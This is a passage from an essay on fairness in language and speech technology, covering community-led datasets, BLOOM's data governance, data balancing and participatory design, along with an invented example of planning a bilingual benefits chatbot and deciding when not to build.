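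The project has produced data but no recogniser, and there seems to be no public figure for how much it has improved Google's software. It is also only partly proactive, because Google's speech products existed long before the recordings, and for Google the data are a way to repair them. Howard could use the recordings to start something else, such as a system its own researchers design for Black patients or students. Google paid for the work and gets a better product, so interest convergence would predict its support for the recordings but not necessarily for a rival system.

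Howard's ownership is unusual in this field. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on fairness in speech technology for speakers of AAE and similar varieties. Thirty-one were mainly technical, 11 came from research on how people use computers, and only 2 came from linguistics. Technical repairs were becoming more common, but the review found little work on who should govern the systems. Governance matters even when the technology works, because software that transcribes AAE more accurately also makes its speakers easier to monitor.

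### BLOOM and the control of text

The three projects above each served one group or region. BigScience tried to apply similar principles to a large language model. More than 1,000 volunteers, coordinated by Hugging Face, took part in 2021 and 2022 and produced BLOOM, a model that covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. They wrote an ethical charter first, which is close to what value sensitive design recommends. They also let any group of three or more fluent speakers add a language, provided that the group helped choose and process the text.

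The organisers wanted the institutions that held the text to keep control of it, with an international body overseeing agreements about what each collection could be used for. They ran out of time to create this body before training began. Instead, they asked some providers for permission, including the French newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept each source separate for as long as possible so that they could trace it. Volunteers chose 62% of the text source by source. The remaining 38% came from a general crawl of the web, and nobody had asked the writers of that text for permission.

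Choosing a language didn't guarantee enough text in it, either. About 30% of the training data was English. Twenty of the 46 languages were from Africa's Niger-Congo family, but Swahili, the best represented of them, made up only about 0.02% of the data. So even after a volunteer got Yoruba onto the list, the model couldn't write it well.

BLOOM's bias scores don't show whether the approach made the model fairer. It scored close to the ideal 50% on English and French versions of CrowS-Pairs, but a model that guessed at random would too. Training took about three and a half months on a French public supercomputer, time worth an estimated €3 million, and newer models soon overtook it. Its documentation of sources has probably been more useful than the model. Anyone can find out what data went into BLOOM and who chose that data, which is impossible for most of the models that replaced it.

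### Balancing the text before training

A team can also change how social groups appear in a model's training text before training it. Qian and colleagues tried this in 2022 in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*. They paid people to rewrite about 98,000 pieces of text so that each mentioned a different gender, race or age group, for example by changing "the old man and his dog" to "the young woman and her dog". They trained a program on the original and rewritten texts to do the rewriting automatically, used it to alter the training text of a language model, and trained that model, FairBERTa, from scratch.

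FairBERTa did better than a similar model on most of the bias measures tested, and about as well on ordinary language tasks. Models fine-tuned on rewritten examples for particular tasks were also less likely to change their answers when someone swapped the group in a question. This was a good result, since many repairs to finished models make them worse at something else. But several of the bias measures are of a kind that often fails to predict how an application will behave. Rewriting can also create falsehoods, such as a history book in which women already have the vote and men campaign for it. And it changes only what a text says about people, so swapping "white" for "Black" won't add African American English to a dataset that has hardly any.

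A more recent experiment balanced languages instead of mentions of groups, with a worse result. In *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) built a small language model for all eleven official written languages of South Africa. Afrikaans and English made up 84% of their text. isiNdebele, which about a million people speak at home, made up 0.02%. Afrikaans has six times as many home speakers as isiNdebele but had 3,000 times as much text. Lombard and colleagues tried limiting Afrikaans and English to 25% each, but the model did measurably worse on later tasks, so they went back to the unbalanced mixture.

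The likely reason is that balancing the data meant throwing most of it away. The other nine languages had about 594 million tokens (words or parts of words) between them. For these to make up half the text, the total can be only about 1.19 billion tokens, down from 3.81 billion. A small model trained on less than a third of the text will usually be worse, and some of what it learns from Afrikaans and English probably helps with the other languages.

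Te Hiku had the opposite experience when it corrected an excess of English by adding Māori speech. The two cases differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest that adding text or speech from the neglected group is safer than removing everyone else's. Adding data is also slower and more expensive, and requires the cooperation of people who may have good reasons to refuse.

### Data taken without asking

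IBM's Diversity in Faces, the set of a million Flickr photographs that led to a lawsuit, was also an attempt to correct an imbalance before training. IBM added ten kinds of description, including skin colour, estimated age and the distances between facial features.

The photographers had published the pictures under licences that allowed reuse, but a photographer's licence isn't consent from the person in the picture. Few people who posed for a friend in 2010 could have expected IBM to measure their facial features. NBC News found that photographers didn't know about the project and that getting a picture removed was very hard. The people who sued relied on an Illinois law that requires written consent before a company collects measurements of someone's face.

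IBM had considered the people whom future software would misclassify but overlooked the people in the photographs. Value sensitive design is meant to prevent this by requiring designers to list everyone a system affects, including those who will never use it. The people in the photographs would have been near the top of that list. Some of them belonged to the groups that the dataset was supposed to help, so IBM was offering them fairer treatment by future software in exchange for photographs it had used without asking.

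Asking people first would have made the dataset smaller and more expensive. Te Hiku's campaign suggests that getting permission may be easier than companies assume, at least when people trust the organisation and want what it is building. IBM would have had a harder time, because many people didn't want the technology it was working on.

### Participation-washing

Asking people can also become a formality. Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a project look fair but gives them no power over it. Labelling data for a few cents is a kind of participation, and so is attending a workshop after a company has made all the important decisions. A simple test is whether the participants could have stopped the project or changed its purpose. Te Hiku's elders could have, and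 Masakhane's members could choose another language or leave. Someone who recorded a few minutes of speech for Howard had no such control, though the university that holds the recordings can refuse to share them.

Many papers on neglected languages claim more than they can support. In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026) read the abstracts and introductions of 100 papers on multilingual NLP and languages with little digital text. Serving a community was a stated goal in 55% of them, and reducing inequality in 48%. Yet 42% commonly relied on weak support, such as anecdotes, self-citations, or broad claims of benefit with little connection to what the researchers had built. Unsupported claims about decolonisation or saving a language appeared in 11%.

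They also compared ten of these papers with ten on the same tasks in widely supported languages, mainly English and Chinese. The technical contributions were similar, but researchers working on neglected languages more often promised large social benefits, such as disaster relief or less ethnic tension. Ousidhoum and colleagues don't attribute this to dishonesty alone. Reviewers may expect researchers to justify working on Hausa, though nobody asks them to justify working on English.

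The 100 papers aren't a random sample. The search terms included "revival" and "decolonization", which would tend to find papers with the most ambitious claims, and some researchers may have given better evidence later in their papers. So the percentages are probably too high for the field as a whole. The main criticism is still convincing, because a new dataset doesn't benefit speakers until somebody uses it for something those speakers want.

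Who gains from participation is a separate problem. About 20% of the datasets, models and other products in the sample clearly belonged to large technology companies. The number of papers in the ACL Anthology with at least 15 authors, which are often collaborations of this sort, rose from 9 in 2020 to 135 in 2025. People whose first paper was one of these almost never published there again. Many have had only a year or two to do so, and some may never have wanted a research career. But a project that recruits students by promising them a research career should be able to show that its participants go on to do research. Masakhane has some evidence of this, since more than ten of its early participants went on to publish their own workshop papers.

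The same standard applies to the successes. Te Hiku can show that its software transcribes recordings, which was the immediate aim. Its larger aim is for more people to speak te reo Māori, and it is not known whether speech recognition has helped.

### A separate system or an adapted one?

Large multilingual models now cover many of the languages that these projects set out to serve. If a company can train one general model and adapt it later, a community may not need to start from scratch. The fairest test would give two teams the same data and budget, then compare the results for the system's future users. One team would design a system with those users, and the other would adapt a general model. There seems to be no published study of this kind, but several come close on the technical side.

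Some studies compare models trained only on a group's languages with adapted general models. AfriBERTa was trained only on African languages, while AfroXLMR is a general model given further training on them. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* reports that AfroXLMR had the best results on labelling tasks and that the smaller AfriBERTa was competitive. Lombard and colleagues' South African model had mixed results against general models. After fine-tuning on isiXhosa, it scored 20.65 on turning data into sentences, compared with 8.9 for Aya, a multilingual model about 100 times larger. On writing isiXhosa headlines, measured on a different scale, it scored 5.67 and Aya scored 15.2. The South African model took 27 hours to train on four chips, which would cost a few hundred dollars to rent, so a narrow system can be good value if it does the one job people need.

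In speech recognition, adapting a general model to individual languages works very well. *BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues, 2026) gave Whisper extra training in one language at a time, often with only about ten hours of recordings. The adapted versions beat the original in 77 of 102 languages, and the median share of wrong characters fell from 15.5% to 7.6%. The improvement was greatest where Whisper had been worst. Some improvement was inevitable, because Whisper didn't support 19 of the languages and the test recordings came from the same collections as the extra training data. The results are still strong evidence against relying on one model for everybody. A model that handles a hundred languages may have too little capacity for each, and unrelated languages can interfere with one another.

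*BuzzASR* provides evidence for specialised systems, but not for systems built from scratch, because all of its models started from Whisper. It isn't evidence for participatory design either, because Singh and colleagues chose the 102 languages based on what an existing dataset covered.

General models are also improving without outside help. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) covers more than 1,600 languages and is free to download. It uses recordings that Meta commissioned or obtained from partners. ElevenLabs, which sells speech software, reports a word error rate of 15.6% for its own model on a standard Māori test, compared with 36.5% for a later version of Whisper. Te Hiku's 10% comes from a different test, so its model may or may not still be ahead.

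Written language is further behind. *AfroBench* (2023) tests large language models in 64 African languages and has since added newer models. All of them did worse than models fine-tuned for each task. The gap between African languages and English was smaller for closed models such as GPT-4o than for open ones. Today's best models would probably do better. Many researchers have stopped training from scratch. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), for example, starts from models by Google, Meta and Alibaba and trains them further on African text.

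All of this has weakened the technical case for building a separate model from scratch, especially for languages with some text or recordings online. It has made ten hours of good recordings worth much more than they were in 2016, which gives the people who make them more bargaining power. Those people are also best placed to notice a fault like "haka mua".

Multilingual models have done less to weaken the case for control. According to a summary by Best of AI, Te Hiku adapted Whisper with its own recordings, and the word error rate fell significantly. The station still said it wouldn't use such a model in its products, because of how OpenAI had obtained the Indigenous recordings. Te Hiku's elders had asked for control before they asked for software, so this decision makes more sense for the station than it might for people who only want accurate transcripts.

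Separate systems are also getting easier to build. Telkom University (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that Keegan and Eng built from less than eight hours of good recordings, though developers usually recommend hundreds. The voice had a word error rate of 6.78%, and the researchers asked 68 fluent speakers to judge it. Its software can run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection, so its owners don't depend on a company to keep it available.

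The big companies still reach more people than any of these projects can, because so many already use their products. In July 2026, Google and New Zealand's Māori Language Commission announced that Google Maps would soon pronounce Māori place names more accurately (Tukaki, 2026, *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*). Far more people will hear this late fix to a general product than will ever use Te Hiku's transcription service, although Google will decide how long the fix lasts.

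## What would a proactive research agenda contain?

Researchers have already proposed most of what a proactive agenda needs, including questions to ask before choosing a task, forms for describing data, and changes to how conferences judge papers. Few teams have tried these proposals on a real project and published the results, so there is little evidence that they produce fairer systems.

### Naming the harm first

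Blodgett and colleagues followed their survey of 146 papers on bias with three recommendations. (These are not the 146 papers proposing bias measures that Delobelle and colleagues reviewed in 2024.) They want researchers to:

- use work from outside NLP on how language and social status affect each other, and treat demeaning portrayals as harmful even when nobody loses a job or a loan
- say which behaviour of a system is harmful, in what way, to whom and why
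- study how the affected communities use language in practice, and reconsider how much power those communities have over the technology

Stating who is harmed and how would have revealed a mismatch between motivation and method in many of the surveyed papers. Thirty papers cited the unfair distribution of jobs, credit or other resources as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

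Work from outside NLP can change what a team decides to build. NLP researchers often call unfamiliar varieties of language "noisy text" and try to "normalise" them. A team that treated African American English (AAE) as a variety with its own grammar would be more likely to build a system that can interpret AAE than a system that rewrites it.

Blodgett and colleagues also repeat the scholar Ruha Benjamin's story about an Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri. When the team was covering Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, the employee asked about African American English, and the boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market". If the story is accurate, someone had decided whom the product would serve before there was a system to audit.

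Blodgett and colleagues suggest involving communities by asking how people find out about a language system, whether they resist it, and how it harms them when it works badly. Schulz and colleagues point out that engineers aren't trained to answer such questions alone. The advice has had a modest effect so far. Of the 50 papers from 2022 that Schulz and colleagues read, 25 cited non-technical work on discrimination, and seven of those cited Blodgett and colleagues.

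### Questions for each stage of development

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed agenda, which covers machine learning in general. It divides a project into seven stages: deciding whether machine learning suits the problem, defining the task, collecting data, preparing the data, training the model, testing it, and using and monitoring it. Of the roughly 1,000 fairness papers it reviewed, about 300 dealt with a specific cause of unfairness at one of these stages. Most concentrated on training the model, and very few on whether to use machine learning at all.

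Only 17% of the 300 offered a way to measure whether a particular design choice would lead to unfairness. Such measurements can be simple. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a health care algorithm that was supposed to identify the sickest patients but predicted medical costs instead. They exposed its bias by checking whether costs tracked illness equally well in Black and white patients. A developer with the same records could have run this check before training a model.

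Looking for a fairer design after a model is in use can take too long. In 2020, the lender Upstart agreed to an investigation of racial discrimination in its lending model. The investigators found a gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants, then tested many combinations of inputs to look for a fairer model. They found one that was somewhat less accurate, but by then Upstart had updated its model.

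Black and colleagues recommend five kinds of research:

- recording the choices that real development teams make
- connecting the researchers who find problems through interviews with those who design technical repairs
- studying how repairs affect one another, since collecting more examples from a neglected group can make a model less fair if the labels are biased
- filling the gaps at neglected stages, and developing more ways to measure the effect of a choice in advance
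- helping developers choose between designs that are all imperfect

Black and colleagues also offer "pipeline cards", a list of questions for developers about what the alternatives to a new system are, whether the organisation can maintain it, and what would make someone shut it down. They were still testing the cards in 2023.

Their evidence that developers need such help comes from a class of 37 graduate students who had already studied machine learning. After a 45-minute lecture on how each stage can cause harm, the students had half an hour to analyse an example in groups. Many couldn't connect a harm to a plausible cause. One group suggested that a child welfare tool disadvantaged Black families because it recorded only three racial categories, which wouldn't explain the disadvantage. The exercise shows that a lecture isn't enough, but nobody compared these students with others who had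 used the cards.

### Documenting data and repairs

Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets" in 2018, in which a dataset's creators record how they collected it, what it is for and what its limits are. This warns later users and may also make the creators notice a problem while they can still fix it. For example, a datasheet for the tweets used to train abuse filters could have recorded that searching for listed words had brought in too much AAE. A preliminary study by Boyd (2021) reported that datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems, but Black and colleagues knew of no evaluation of datasheets in a real project.

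Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, propose something similar for mitigation methods. Each sheet records what a method does and at what stage, which definition of fairness it uses, what software it needs and where people have tested it. They have published 24 sheets on a searchable website.

Fairness toolkits need clearer documentation. Defrance and colleagues checked the documentation for 20 methods in five toolkits, and it didn't make clear whether 13 of the methods could handle more than two groups. Even for reweighing, they couldn't find the method's definition of fairness in the AI Fairness 360 documentation.

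These sheets mainly help people repair systems, but a team could also use them at the planning stage. *FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the choice of repair depends partly on access to the model. A team that expects to need to change a model's weights should therefore not build its product on a model it can reach only through an API.

### Reviewing, funding and access

*On the Origins of Bias in NLP* (Elsafoury and Abercrombie, 2023) suggests that conferences award "social responsibility badges" to papers that a special committee has audited. It also recommends competitions that test how systems affect different groups, more social scientists on research teams, and better teaching of ethics and auditing. A badge would give researchers some career reward for careful work, although it could easily become a formality.

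A badge would also come late, since reviewers usually see a paper after the research is finished. The NeurIPS machine learning conference had this problem in 2020, when it asked authors to describe the wider consequences of their work. Some journals in psychology and medicine instead review a study's plan and agree to publish whatever the results. An NLP journal that did the same could publish a well-run project that ended with a decision not to build anything.

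Funders could pay for planning separately from development. A team whose only grant is for building a chatbot has a reason to conclude that a chatbot is needed. A small first grant could cover consultation and a comparison of alternatives, and a larger second one could pay for the chosen option. The budget should also include payments to the people consulted and several years of monitoring. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement in NLP, but trying it would cost little.

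*Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), which tested how language models answer library users' questions, recommends open models because they let libraries control their own systems. An open model also stays available for repeat tests. Companies with closed models could offer part of this benefit by keeping old versions running for auditors and announcing changes in advance.

### An invented example: benefits advice in two languages

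In this invented example, 70% of a city's residents mainly speak English and 30% mainly speak Spanish. The city wants a chatbot to tell people which welfare benefits they could claim.

The team starts by paying 40 residents for interviews. Some receive benefits, some were refused, and some never applied. It also talks to benefits advisers and to people who say they would never use a chatbot. Twelve of the residents, half of them Spanish speakers, form a panel that can stop the launch.

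Next, the team measures the existing telephone service. Test callers wait an average of 10 minutes in English and 35 in Spanish. In 2% of calls, advisers make a serious mistake, meaning one that would lead someone to miss a benefit they could get. The panel asks whether the city should hire more bilingual advisers instead. The city can afford enough to cut the Spanish wait to 25 minutes, so it hires them and continues with the chatbot.

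The team then lists the harms it expects, starting with wrong advice, because misinformation was the most common hazard in *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of publicly reported failures of language model applications. The paper also found that existing safety filters left a significant gap in protection, which is a good reason not to rely on adding a filter at the end.

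| Expected harm | Who would suffer | Design choice | Requirement for launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone misses a benefit because of wrong advice | Anyone eligible, especially people who can't check the English rules | The chatbot suggests benefits to apply for, and sends doubtful cases to an adviser instead of rejecting them | At most 4 serious mistakes in 1,000 test questions in each language |
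| Spanish answers are less complete | Spanish speakers | Advisers write the source material in both languages | 95% confidence that the gap in complete answers is under 3 percentage points |
| The chatbot misunderstands people who mix languages | Bilingual residents | Residents contribute examples of how they would ask | The same limit on serious mistakes in 1,000 mixed-language questions |
| Immigration authorities obtain conversations | Immigrants and their families | The chatbot explains the rules on immigration status without asking about it, and deletes conversations unless the user agrees to a review | An outside security test finds no stored conversations that should have been deleted |
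| The city closes the telephone line | People who are offline or find typing hard | The city promises in writing to keep the line open | The panel has the signed promise |

With four serious mistakes in 1,000 questions, the team could be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, but with five it could not. If about 95% of answers in each language are complete, testing 1,000 questions per language gives a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points on the gap between languages. A measured gap of 1 point would pass, but a gap of 2 points would fail because the true gap could be almost 4.

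The panel chooses a limit of 1% because advisers make serious mistakes in 2% of calls and a chatbot should do better, partly because its users may be less likely to question it. Statistics can't determine the right limit, and another panel might accept 2% in exchange for shorter waits.

Everyone agrees in advance that the chatbot won't launch if it still fails after two rounds of repairs. If only the English version passes, withholding it would treat English and Spanish speakers equally but help neither, so the panel decides to allow an English launch only if the city uses the advisers' spare time to answer Spanish calls.

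In the first test, the chatbot makes 2 serious mistakes in English and 11 in Spanish. Bilingual advisers trace most of the Spanish mistakes to a housing term that people from different countries understand differently. The team rewrites the material and tests the chatbot on new questions, since it could otherwise pass by learning the old ones. This time it makes 3 serious mistakes in Spanish. It meets the other requirements too, and the panel approves the launch.

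After the launch, advisers read 200 conversations a month in each language, with users' permission. If they find six serious mistakes in either language, the team takes that version offline and sends its users to the telephone line. If the true rate were still 1%, this would cause a false alarm in fewer than 2% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, the first monthly check would catch it more than 90% of the time. People who give permission may differ from those who don't, so the team also sends test questions. It repeats the full test whenever the benefit rules or the underlying model change, and checks each year whether more eligible Spanish speakers are claiming benefits.

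The project needs detection to measure the old service, test the new one, find the cause of the mistakes and monitor the chatbot after launch. These tests are actionable because people have agreed how they would respond to each result. The process is slow and fairly expensive, though, so a small city might reasonably test fewer questions and accept more uncertainty.

### Can anyone foresee the harms?

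The forecasts in this example are easy to make because the city is invented. Real projects face a dilemma that David Collingridge described around 1980. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his explanation: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

General-purpose models make this worse because their developers can't list everything people will do with them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

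Researchers don't forecast much at present. *That's important, but* (Do and Jiang, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists, who generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. The main obstacles were the lack of a formal process and the pressure to publish quickly. The NeurIPS statements contain many predictions. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) analysed the content of hundreds of these statements, but not whether their predictions came true.

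Plenty of tools can help developers anticipate harms. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) lists many templates for assessing harms before release, including one from Microsoft. Among the tools that use language models, AHA! suggests how a planned system could harm different groups, and Farsight shows developers news of past failures that resemble what they are building.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes one of the newest tools for anticipating a product's risks. The tool compares a planned product with 2,034 past incidents and picks the most relevant ones. A language model preferred its choices to those of a simpler method in 86.2% of comparisons. However, people checked only a sample of these judgments, and the tool had learned what counts as relevant from another language model's ratings. The 21 people who tried it seemed to consider a wider range of risks,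 but the study didn't test whether any of those risks became real.

Automated forecasts may also miss the people who most need them. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) warns that language models inherit gaps from their training data. Collecting complaints from the public has a similar problem. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) gathered reports of AI harms from Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The paper leaves open whether users' worries reliably predict actual harm.

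We therefore don't know how well either researchers or AI tools forecast harms from language systems. A fair test would have teams write down predictions with probabilities before launch, then compare them with what had happened a year or two later. It would have to count false alarms as well as misses, because a list of 100 possible harms will probably include the one that occurs, but no team can design against all 100.

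Even without that test, the dilemma is less serious for harms that have happened before. After the 2019 studies of abuse filters, it was easy to predict that a new filter might misjudge reclaimed slurs. We can also safely predict that a model trained on almost no text in a dialect will handle it badly. The developer of a general-purpose model can make broad forecasts like these, and an organisation that uses the model for one purpose, such as benefits advice, can make more specific ones.

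Harms that nobody foresees require a different response, which is to keep the technology easy to change. Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless, and favoured rules that adapt to new evidence. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly recommends that public bodies act on the best evidence they have, state what they don't know, monitor the results and revise their controls. The invented city keeps its telephone line so that it can easily switch the chatbot off. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) adds methods such as writing scenarios and surveying experts in several rounds. These may help people consider more harms, but they can't guarantee that none are missed.

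### Is a better system the wrong kind of answer?

People disagree about what counts as discrimination, and Schulz and colleagues say a democratic society should settle the question, not technology companies. They think researchers who focus on better technology misunderstand discrimination by treating it like the safety of an automatic door, where everyone can agree what "safe" means and engineers can then provide it.

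They also want researchers to focus on injustice instead of harm, because a lawful punishment can harm someone without wronging them, and some injustices cause no obvious harm. For example, Kenyan workers earned about $2 an hour cleaning up toxic text for ChatGPT. They argue that this arrangement is unjust, even if the pay is good locally and the work leaves no psychological damage, because it depends on inequalities left by colonialism. Only one of the 50 papers they read mentioned harm to people who help produce AI systems.

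Training a face recognition system on more varied faces can make it equally accurate for everyone. But if the police use it to watch a minority more closely, greater accuracy could make that minority worse off, even though a test of error rates would show an improvement.

This is a good argument against treating equal accuracy as proof of fairness, but a less convincing one against technical work in general. Schulz and colleagues say years of investment have produced no technical solution to algorithmic discrimination, and suggest this is because researchers misunderstand the problem. But the problem may simply be hard, and social reforms haven't ended discrimination either. Elsafoury and Abercrombie go further, arguing that the only way to fix bias in NLP is to address the social problems behind it. Yet Microsoft greatly reduced its face software's errors on darker-skinned women while racism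 persisted.

"Injustice" can also be hard to turn into a design requirement, and Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute its meaning. They reply that engineers shouldn't have to define it alone, and that NLP should include people who study society as well as people who write code.

Suppose the law denies housing benefit to some immigrants in the invented city who pay the same taxes as their neighbours. A perfect chatbot would explain this rule accurately in two languages, but it wouldn't change it. The team can't change the law either, but it can publish how many people ask about the rule, and the panel can use those figures to campaign against it. The chatbot is still worth having for everyone who qualifies. The city would be wrong only if it presented the chatbot as a solution to the unfair rule.

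### When not to build

Some systems would be harmful however carefully a team designed them. Blodgett and colleagues mention software that guesses people's gender from their appearance. Hamidi and colleagues (2018) studied transgender people's experiences of this software and found that it imposes a standard of what a "normal" man or woman looks like. More training data might make the guesses more accurate, but people may still prefer to state their gender themselves. Elsafoury and Abercrombie give an example closer to language, software that infers race from surnames and postcodes, which businesses can use to collect ethnicity data illegally.

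A complete ban on such tools would hinder fairness research, because people who test for bias use similar ones, as Sap and colleagues did to infer dialect. It may make more sense to restrict how people use them, for instance by allowing estimates about large groups but not decisions about individuals.

Other systems aren't worth building because they don't work, or because something simpler works better. Black and colleagues cite extensive evidence of products on the market that fail at their basic task. Their first stage, deciding whether machine learning suits the problem, gives a team a formal chance to stop. They found very little published work on how teams had made that decision, so teams can't learn much from one another. Publishing decisions not to build, with the reasons, would be an easy improvement.

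The alternative to a system can be unfair too. *Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) describes the algorithm that assigned exam grades in England when the pandemic stopped students from sitting A-levels. It systematically downgraded students from poorer schools, and the government abandoned it after protests. Schools' own assessments replaced it, but teachers can also be biased. Universities still needed some way to choose students, so not building the algorithm would have left a hard problem to solve.

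A team that refuses to build something can't stop others from building it. If the city abandons its chatbot, some residents will ask a general chatbot about their benefits, and nobody will have tested its answers on the city's rules. This is a reason to compare a planned system with what people would otherwise use, but it doesn't justify every project. If immigration authorities could force the city to record conversations and hand them over, better Spanish wouldn't make the chatbot safe for the people most afraid to use it. In that case, the panel should reject it, and the city should spend the money on more bilingual advisers.
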